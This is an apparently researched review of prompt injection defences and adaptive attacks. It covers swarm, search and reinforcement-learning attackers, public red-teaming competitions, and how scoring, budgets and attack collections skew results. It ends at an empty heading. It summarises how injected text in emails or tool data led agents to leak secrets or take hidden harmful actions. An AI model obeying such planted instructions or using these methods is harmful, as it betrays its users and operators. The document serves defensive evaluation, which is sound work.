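An attacker's strength depends on choices the tester makes, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those choices can matter. Its attacker, from Google DeepMind, is a group of 16 agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make a model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request, with the right details filled in. The table gives the number of scenarios in which it succeeded within its attack budget, which is the number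 of tries allowed per scenario.

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |

A tester who had only the weaker attackers would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack, but the model failed in a third of the scenarios against a stronger attacker with about twice the budget. These figures do not predict how often a thief would succeed, because the unrelated actions were mostly harmless and a model that performs them might still refuse to steal. Google had also switched off the protections it normally runs outside the model.

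An attacker's success also depends on what it can see. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 8 scenarios when it could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as well as its actions, and in none when it could read only the actions. The tester of the furniture maker's filter should let the attacker see whatever a supplier with its own copy of the filter could see, including the filter's verdict on every draft.

The tester also has to decide what the attacker starts with and whether it may carry lessons from one case to the next. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, a ready-made collection of strategies made almost no difference (66 successes with it, 65 without). But an attacker that started with no strategies and recorded what worked as it went succeeded 95 times. The claim for the hinge filter covers suppliers who may keep and share notes for two months, so a test that wiped the attacker's memory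 between negotiations would be too easy to pass.

Most tests stop at the first success or when the budget runs out. This is fine for counting broken scenarios, as long as the tester publishes how success grew with the number of tries.

### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They fall into four groups:

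- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording to the model's instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a different request and becomes suspicious if it takes the same actions anyway.

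RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants harmful content. The rest protect against prompt injection.

Nasr and colleagues used human attackers and three kinds of automated attacker. The first automated attacker used the model's internal gradients to choose changes to the text, and they tried it only on RPO because such attacks are still unreliable. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which had 32 sessions of five attempts on each case and got better at attacking the particular defence as it trained. The third was a search attacker that used a language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per case.

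The trained attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attacker reached 96%.

The other seven defences can be added to any model. The table shows their results on 80 AgentDojo cases. A case counts as broken if any of the search attacker's attempts succeeded. The last column covers ordinary tasks with no attack.

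| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
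| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed in every case, even without a defence, so a static test could not have shown any difference between these tools. The search attacker succeeded in 75% of the same cases. The defences did not make attacks take much more work either. Against Gemini, the median number of tries before a success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

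Giving the search attacker details of a defence's design made it more successful. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 76% of cases without any such details and in 95% when Nasr and colleagues supplied them.

The human part of the study was an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page, watched the agent's actions and tried again. They defeated every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both people and the search attacker tried, while the search attacker succeeded in 20.

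That comparison slightly favors the humans, because it sets independent attempts by hundreds of people against a single run of the search attacker. Only three people tried all 29 cases. The best succeeded about 75% of the time, roughly two cases more than the search attacker, and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

The competition also shows why the unit of a success rate matters. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The difference probably comes from repeat submissions rather than from PromptGuard weakening the agent. The organisers paid for the shortest successful text, so people had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked.

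The study tested the defences on different benchmarks and against different attackers, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. When attacking the filters, the attacker saw a confidence score as well as a verdict, which is more than some commercial products reveal. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They recommend testing such designs on tasks where the plan depends on outside data, and buying hinges is one such task.

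### Replies and later tests

The group that developed Meta-SecAlign accepts the result. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) write that adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. Sitawarin, who built the search attacker for Nasr and colleagues, is a co-author of *SecPO*.

They blame two features of the training. Meta-SecAlign learned only from weak, pre-written attacks, and its training penalised it for drifting too far from the original, undefended model. That penalty is meant to preserve usefulness, but on a text that contains an attack, the undefended model tends to obey the attacker, so the penalty pulls in the wrong direction. *SecPO* changes the reference point:

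target behaviour on the attacked text = undefended model's behaviour on the same text without the attack

The developers can compute the right-hand side because they insert the attacks themselves and still have the clean text. They also train on much stronger attacks, which they find by automated search. Under Nasr and colleagues' search attack, with 800 tries per task, the new model failed on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, while Meta-SecAlign, built on the same base model, failed on 78.8%. The new model's highest failure rate across three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, and its usefulness did not noticeably fall.

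This is real progress, and it suggests that adaptive testing improves defences as well as breaking them. But the threat model assumes the attacker cannot use the model's weights, which Chen and colleagues have published. They do report that the new model resists one common attack on the weights better than before.

Other retests have had more mixed results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the 12 defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. The highest attack success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was only 11.5 percentage points. Both increases are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, perhaps because the attackers were weaker or because small models often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

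Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before it was sent let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. For the hinge buyer, though, such a check would still miss hints about the budget.

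Progent, which checks every tool call against fixed rules, also held up in a small test by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. It cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Since the tailored attack did worse than the static ones, it can't have been a very demanding test. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single hand-written template and a weak model, and they say the result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat but doesn't establish it.

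### Live attacks and saved ones

A tester could save an adaptive attacker's successful attacks and run them against the next tool, which takes less work than searching for new ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much less effective reusing attacks is than running a new search.

Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, each with a role for the defending agent, some text that the attacker controls, and a program that checks whether the attack worked. In one, the defender recommends whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. An attacking model has up to 15 rounds and receives the defender's response after each one. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, as if the attacker had opened a new conversation.

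Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. There were five battles for every scenario and pair of models, 945 in total. The attackers had won 3 battles after one round, 35 after three, 85 after ten and 108 (11.4%) after fifteen, and the number was still rising.

Extra attempts alone do not explain the increase. In a separate experiment with three scenarios, attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they could not. Most of the 13 wins came from Opus, so the benefit depends on an attacker that can learn from its failures.

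Jain and colleagues tested saved attacks by replaying 62 winning sequences of attempts three times each against all three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials against the other models. This rate of transfer between models varied greatly with direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while sequences that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

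A saved attack set can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as miss attacks. When sequences first found against other models were replayed, they succeeded in 2.7% of trials against Opus and 40.3% against Gemini, a 15-fold difference. In the live battles, the rates were 7.9% and 16.8%, about a twofold difference. The replays cover a different mix of scenarios, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable, but a developer using replays to choose between the models could easily overestimate the gap. Saved attacks are still useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness.

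The choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. Opus won 16.8% of its battles as attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. Against each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different winning inputs as the best attacker alone, though in three times as many battles.

Overall rates also hid opposite weaknesses. In a follow-up with 60 battles per model, Opus gave away a previous user's password in 30 battles and Gemini in 3. In the paper-review scenario, forged reviewer scores fooled Gemini in 26 battles but never fooled Opus. A paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict earlier material stopped every attack in the paper-review scenario but had no effect on the password leaks.

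The scoring rule mattered just as much. Under the main rule, attackers succeeded against Opus slightly less often than against GPT-5.4 (7.9% vs. 9.5%). When Jain and colleagues also counted secrets that appeared elsewhere in the output, such as inside a refusal, the rates rose to 15.2% for Opus and 10.8% for GPT-5.4, which reversed the order.

In another experiment, defenders did better when they had a memory. The same attacker won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that started afresh, but only 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered the conversation. The furniture maker could let its agent keep notes on each supplier, although the notes wouldn't help if a supplier could register under a new name.

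### The AgentBeats Security Arena

In addition to the controlled experiment of 945 battles between frontier models, Jain and colleagues organised a competition, the AgentBeats Security Arena, on the same 21 scenarios in March and April 2026. Teams submitted attacking and defending programs that all had to use the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, so the differences between the programs came from their design.

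Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from the same competition as *Adaptive Adversaries*. The same three people wrote both accounts, and both describe 21 hidden scenarios, the same model and about 17,580 scored battles. But the win counts differ. *Adaptive Adversaries* reports 3,439 attacker wins, or 19.6% of the scored battles, and even its strictest recount leaves 2,328. Lambda calls its 1,433 attacks "clean" but does not explain how it selected them. Dividing 1,433 by the number of battles would give a success rate of 8%, which would make the defenders look far better than they were.

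The organisers' original records had 4,277 wins. The defending program had crashed or run out of time in 838 of those, so Jain and colleagues removed them from the main analysis. That is the right decision for the disclosure rule, since a crashed agent leaks nothing. A buyer who also cares about completed purchases would want a separate count of the crashes.

In the remaining battles, attackers beat the weakest defending program 32.2% of the time and the strongest 5.7%, even though both ran on the same model. The strongest program had crashed in about half of its battles, so its lead is less certain than it looks.

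Lambda grouped the winning attacks by how they tried to persuade the defender. Four patterns accounted for 46% of these attacks and together worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One pattern worked against both an agent that approves expenses and an agent that reorders industrial stock. A tester may therefore learn more from fifty variations of each of several patterns than from a thousand variations of one. About 9% of the winning attacks were nearly identical to one that failed, sometimes differing by only one word, so a defender that blocks one version of an attack may still fall for a slightly different one.

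The hidden scenarios separated general attackers from specialised ones. Two teams moved 13 places or more between the public and hidden rankings, one down and one up. The team that fell had built an attacker that recognised each public scenario and chose a prepared approach for it. The other team's attacker picked among general methods.

### Signs of a weak adaptive test

A security tool's maker can call almost any test adaptive, so buyers need to check whether the attacker was effective. The simplest check is to run the same attacker with the security tool switched off. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), attacks on a Llama 3.1 8B agent never succeeded even without a defense, because the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks and could not reliably call its tools.

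*CounterSteer* (2026) includes this control. Its adaptive attacker succeeded 67% of the time against one undefended model and 73% against another, so a defence could lower these rates substantially. Against a third model, the attacker succeeded only 38% of the time without the *CounterSteer* defence and 31% with it, so we can learn much less from that model about how well the defence works.

Another warning sign in the same experiment is that revising the attacks added almost nothing. Against the PromptGuard filter on one model, the attacker succeeded 52.7% of the time, but its starting texts alone succeeded 49.9% of the time. The attacker had only six rounds of revision. The PIGuard filter looked fairly strong under those conditions, with an attack success rate of 16.6%, but Nasr and colleagues broke it in 49% to 71% of cases on other models with up to 800 tries.

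An attacker's success rate should normally rise with its budget until it has broken most of the cases it can. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Kurakin and colleagues found that Prompt Siren, an open-source attacker, broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases, and changing its number of turns did not seem to help. Their own attacker broke 6 of the 80 within 25 tries. If success does not rise with the budget, the tool may be strong or the attacker may be stuck, and testing with a second, different attacker is the best way to find out which.

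An adaptive attack that succeeds less often than a static one also needs explaining. In *SecOPD*'s tests, static attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 28.9% of cases, but a basic adaptive attack succeeded in only 5.5%. A developer who stopped testing there could have reported the lower figure. An attacker trained specifically against Meta-SecAlign succeeded in 94.0% of cases, nearly as often as it did with no defence.

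Some attackers fail for reasons unrelated to the tool. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that models with strong safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks, and a careless tester would count each refusal as a success for the defence. Success also depends on the attack method. On one small model, a search attack succeeded 45.2% of the time and a gradient attack 24.1%. Attacks prepared on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so a tester who prepares attacks on a cheaper substitute model may conclude that the real system is secure. Attacks did transfer to new tasks on the same model, so the hinge filter's attacker could benefit from its 500 practice negotiations even though each counted negotiation has a new budget.

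Buyers often can't repeat an adaptive test because, as Kurakin and colleagues point out, most teams keep their attack code or attacking models private for fear of misuse. In that case, a buyer should at least ask for the attacker's success rate without the tool, its success rate after each number of tries, and a new run by someone the maker doesn't pay.

Another gap is adaptive testing of whole multi-agent systems, since nearly all the experiments above attack one agent at a time. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a system of ten agents, but with three pre-written variants of each attack. All four kinds of attack succeeded more than 60% of the time, which shows that the system was weak. But if a new tool stopped all of those variants, its maker still wouldn't know whether it could stop attacks adapted to it.

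## Running a public competition with human attackers

The human part of the study by Nasr and colleagues showed that software still misses weaknesses that people find. A public competition with prizes is the usual way to get hundreds of skilled people to attack the same system. The organiser's choices largely determine what the results can show.

### The Agent Red Teaming competition

Gray Swan, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one of the largest competitions from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a policy. In one, the agent worked as a medical clerk, and the attacker had to make it reveal another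 patient's records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and entrants made every model commit every kind of violation the organisers had set as a target.

Those totals imply a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, but Zou and colleagues give an average of 12.7%, probably because they divide by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. Indirect attacks, which put instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Part of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios, but it suggests that the furniture maker should worry more about instructions hidden in quotations than about direct attacks by its own clerks.

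### What the organiser decides

The organiser first chooses what people attack. The 2025 competition tested models with a policy in their instructions and no external filter, so its results apply to models, not security tools. To test the hinge filter, an organiser would need to offer the same agent with and without it and randomly assign negotiations to the two versions. All targets should also become available on the same day. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because entrants had already practised their methods on other models.

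The results of a public competition depend heavily on what attackers can see. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited anyone to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody got the secret. But the assistant was told not to reply, because replies cost too much, so most attackers learned nothing from a failure, and they sent only about three emails each. At first the assistant also read emails in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its notes that it was probably facing a security exercise. A purchasing agent that meets one dishonest supplier a month would not have these clues.

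The rules page for Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* required entrants to write every attack by hand. This kept software from flooding the results, but a real thief can use software, so the competition may have underestimated what a skilled person with good tools could do. An organiser could run a separate track for automated entries and compare the results of the two tracks.

An AI judge ruled on each entry immediately, and entrants who disagreed could ask a human expert to review the ruling. The UK institute supplied experts, and the US AI Safety Institute joined as co-judge shortly before the competition ended, as Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April. Appeals correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because entrants don't appeal when the judge wrongly accepts one. The organiser therefore also needs to check a random sample of accepted attacks.

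Prizes determine where people put their effort. The $171,800 was divided as follows:

- $86,000 for the people with the most successes
- $45,000 shared equally among successes, up to a limit
- $25,800 for being first to produce all of a week's target behaviours on one model
- $10,000 for finding harmless requests that agents refused
- $5,000 for newcomers.

A success counted once per person, model and behaviour, so entrants could not earn more by resubmitting an attack against the same target. They could earn more by reusing it on other targets, of which there were up to 968 (22 models × 44 scenarios). This encourages people to look for attacks that work widely, but gives them less reason to look for a second way to attack the same agent. The prize money came to less than $3 per successful attempt, so someone with an attack worth thousands of pounds to a thief would have had little financial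 reason to reveal it.

The prize for reporting unjustified refusals is worth copying, because attackers otherwise have no reason to report that a tool blocks honest suppliers.

Entrants had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the competition ended, which gave developers some time to respond. The rule also made copying harder, so two people who used the same method were more likely to have found it separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the prizes, and entrants attacked these companies' models. The site hid the models' names, which made it harder for entrants to single out one company.

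### How the attacks became a benchmark

Zou and colleagues turned the results into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. For each pair of model and scenario, they kept up to five attacks that a stricter AI judge accepted, for a total of 4,700 out of a possible 4,840.

They ran these attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks, most models broke them in close to 100% of scenarios, and with 100 attacks, nearly all models did so in nearly all scenarios.

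The ten attempts came from a collection of attacks that had each already succeeded against some model, in many cases the one under test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini provide a fairer check because they had not been in the competition, and the attacks worked well on them too. A dishonest supplier starting from nothing would probably need many more than ten attempts, but one who obtained such a collection might not.

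Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. One attack, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded for 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. If five suppliers' agents and the buyer's agent all run on related models, one attack could therefore affect the whole market.

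Zou and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that more capable models tended to be only slightly harder to attack, with many exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness, and GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist attacks a little and o3-mini hardly at all. So the furniture maker can't assume that upgrading its agent's model will protect the budget.

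### The indirect prompt injection competition

A later Gray Swan competition concentrated on planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them succeeded, against 13 models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, describes the same competition for a general audience in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

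The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Entrants wrote text for one fixed place, such as the body of an email, and the agent then took a single turn, in which it could use several tools. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

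What counts as a successful attack greatly changes the comparison between models. The table shows the most and least vulnerable models in the competition. The second row divides the attack success rate for each model by the share of its harmful actions that also passed the check on the reply.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, hidden or not | About 16% | About 2% |
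| Scenarios that someone broke | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Collected attacks that worked when replayed | 45% | 2.5% |

Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable in the first row, about 8 times in the second and less than 3 times in the third. Of the per-attempt measures, the second row is the most relevant to the furniture maker's payment rule, because money sent to the wrong account is gone even if the agent mentions it afterwards. If a supplier has plenty of time, the third row matters more.

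The way attempts are counted has a similar effect. Participants could try an attack, watch what the agent did and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, so successes made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates are based on all attempts, so a working attack that a participant did not submit counts as a failure.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, because attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. This is true of the attackers' access but not of their effort, since successes rose roughly in line with attempts and attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. They would probably have broken more scenarios in a longer competition. Some models also received more attention than others, although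 most had 130 to 160 attackers each.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus. A tester with limited time would therefore do well to collect attacks against the strongest model available and then try them on the rest.

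Some attacks failed when repeated, even on the model they had originally beaten. The judges had run each attack only once, and a model can respond differently to the same text. Organisers can replay each winning attack several times to find out which ones work reliably.

CAISI and the UK institute receive the full results, which CAISI plans to use to improve its own security tests and to advise on later competitions. Each participating developer receives only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The public gets the test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model. Restricting access limits misuse, but a company choosing between two models has to trust the published figures or ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark. Independent access to the data matters because Anthropic proposed the competition and staff from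 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper.

### LLMail-Inject, where people attacked the defences

In its *LLMail-Inject* competition, Microsoft asked people to attack defences instead of undefended models. Each attack was one email to a simulated user whose AI assistant could read and send mail. It succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence missed it and the assistant sent a particular message to the attacker. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report that 839 people sent 461,640 emails in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

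Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) named defences at the launch, and entrants could read how they worked. Spotlighting marks outside text as data. Prompt Shield is Microsoft's own classifier. TaskTracker checks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads the emails. Another defence asks a language model to judge whether an email contains an attack, and the last combines all four. The organisers set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. Entrants could not see the email assistant's exact instructions or its replies, but they did learn which steps of an attack had worked.

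The table gives results from the first phase. The second column covers only the level where the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant used GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Teams that broke it, of those that tried | Average attempts before a team's first success, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
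| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 |
| All four together | 17% | Not reported |

Counting teams rather than emails is a good choice here, because one team's thousands of failed emails can make a weak defence look strong. Fewer than 1% of the first phase's emails succeeded from start to finish, yet Prompt Shield failed to stop most of the teams that tried to steal the figure. The last column leaves out teams that never succeeded, so it probably understates the effort needed against the better defences.

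Abdelnabi and colleagues also recorded what the assistant did with emails that the detectors caught. About 21,400 of those would otherwise have succeeded, while 3,000 others got through and did succeed, so the defences stopped about 88% of the emails that could work. This calculation needed no separate undefended group. The furniture maker's tester could do the same by running a copy of the negotiation in which a filter flags messages without blocking them.

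Emails that worked well on the assistant were easier to detect. The assistant tried to send an email after reading 19% of the detected messages but only 4% of the undetected ones. Some of the undetected emails were probably too mild to count as attacks, but avoiding detection often seems to have made attacks less effective. A filter can therefore help even against attackers who know how to get past it.

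The competition did not measure usefulness as carefully as security. With Phi-3, a smaller model, Spotlighting stopped almost every attack when the assistant had many emails to read, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't handle the altered text. An earlier competition guarded against this problem by testing whether defences preserved usefulness before anyone attacked them. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams submitted 72 defences and the organisers accepted only the 44 that passed. Attackers then held 137,063 conversations with the accepted defences.

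For the second phase of its competition, Microsoft strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody broke the full combination of defences with GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the organisers changed several parts at once, so the result does not show which change helped. They also received only a quarter as many emails as in the first phase.

Microsoft published nearly everything, including all 208,095 distinct emails. It withheld the Prompt Shield classifier but released its verdict on each email, so anyone can recalculate the results, including those that reflect poorly on Microsoft's own product. Other researchers can also test the emails on new targets. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on later models, 32% succeeded against Meta SecAlign and 23% against GPT-5. On older benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign.

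### Whether more attacks mean more knowledge

A thousand versions of one trick may reveal a single weakness, so the attack counts that organisers like to advertise can be misleading. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes a better defence. They used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks and retrained small models on the attacks that worked. They then tried three new kinds of attack on 40 other tasks and recorded the worst result for each retrained model.

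| Model and training method | Attacks collected, PISmith | Attacks collected, RL-Hammer | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 7,132 | 4,282 | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 7,132 | 4,282 | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,783 | 1,671 | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
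| Llama 8B, copying good examples | 1,783 | 1,671 | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported the study for Help Net Security on 20 November and led with the finding that training on the bigger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of four tests. The comparison is between two retrained agents, so it does not mean that training on more attacks made an agent more vulnerable than before. Zorz also explains that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them, so both collections seem to have improved that model's defences.

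The evidence about size is also weak. Only the first row has a large gap (19 against 11), and even that could be partly chance. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and in the Llama rows PISmith's collection was only 7% bigger. The two attackers also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would be to train one copy of a model on all of PISmith's attacks and another on a random half of them. He and colleagues do show that collecting more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence.

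Their explanation is that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies. To check this, they had a language model describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into recurring strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained attacks from an unrelated source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run. An attacker that earned extra reward for new strategies reached about 0.60. Models that He and colleagues retrained on its attacks failed on at most 10% of the 40 tasks under adaptive attack. They also used a better training method, so this result can't be attributed to the variety of attacks alone.

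Human attackers also repeat themselves. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. These attacks show how widespread one weakness is, but they shouldn't be counted as 63 different weaknesses.

The emails in *LLMail-Inject* look more varied. When Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped them by wording, 92,615 did not resemble any group. But attacks with different wording can still use the same strategy. RL-Hammer, for example, passed its own check for variety by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

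An organiser should therefore report how many distinct methods worked, how many people found each one independently, and when each first appeared. If new methods are still appearing in the last week, the competition probably ended before people had found most of the methods that work. Paying for each new method would be better than paying for each success, although someone would have to decide what counts as new.

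### The October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan relaunched its competition platform, the Arena, on 20 October 2026. The first event on the new site, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

The targets were closer to the products people use. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers one of the models in the event, describes attacks on "production agent harnesses", meaning the software that runs a model and its tools. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public site had their guardrails on, whereas the organisers of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report had asked developers to switch guardrails off. Keeping them on gives customers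 a more realistic result, but it is then unclear whether the model or the guardrail stopped a failed attack. Testing each model with and without guardrails would answer that question. Gray Swan also runs private competitions, sometimes without guardrails, for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements.

The new rules also require a person to operate each agent under test. Anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't faces a ban from that competition and later ones.

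Attackers have become harder to find. When the Arena opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and clever entrants could usually break even the best-protected ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical work, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The relaunched site therefore has beginners' challenges and training certificates.

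A shrinking pool of attackers makes results hard to compare from year to year. If attacks succeed less often, the agents may be safer or the entrants may be less skilled. An organiser could include the same older model in every round, with new scenarios each time, to get some idea of which is true.

Competitions also supply attacks for automated testing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 Arena competitions and 8.5 million conversations, and the company uses attacks from them to train Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. According to Reflection AI, Shade's individual injection attempts rarely worked against Beam, but it eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Shade had been trained against Claude models, so Reflection AI advises caution in comparing Shade's results across models. A competition can therefore influence testing for years, and so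 can any bias in which models people chose to attack.

### What this says about tools for interacting agents

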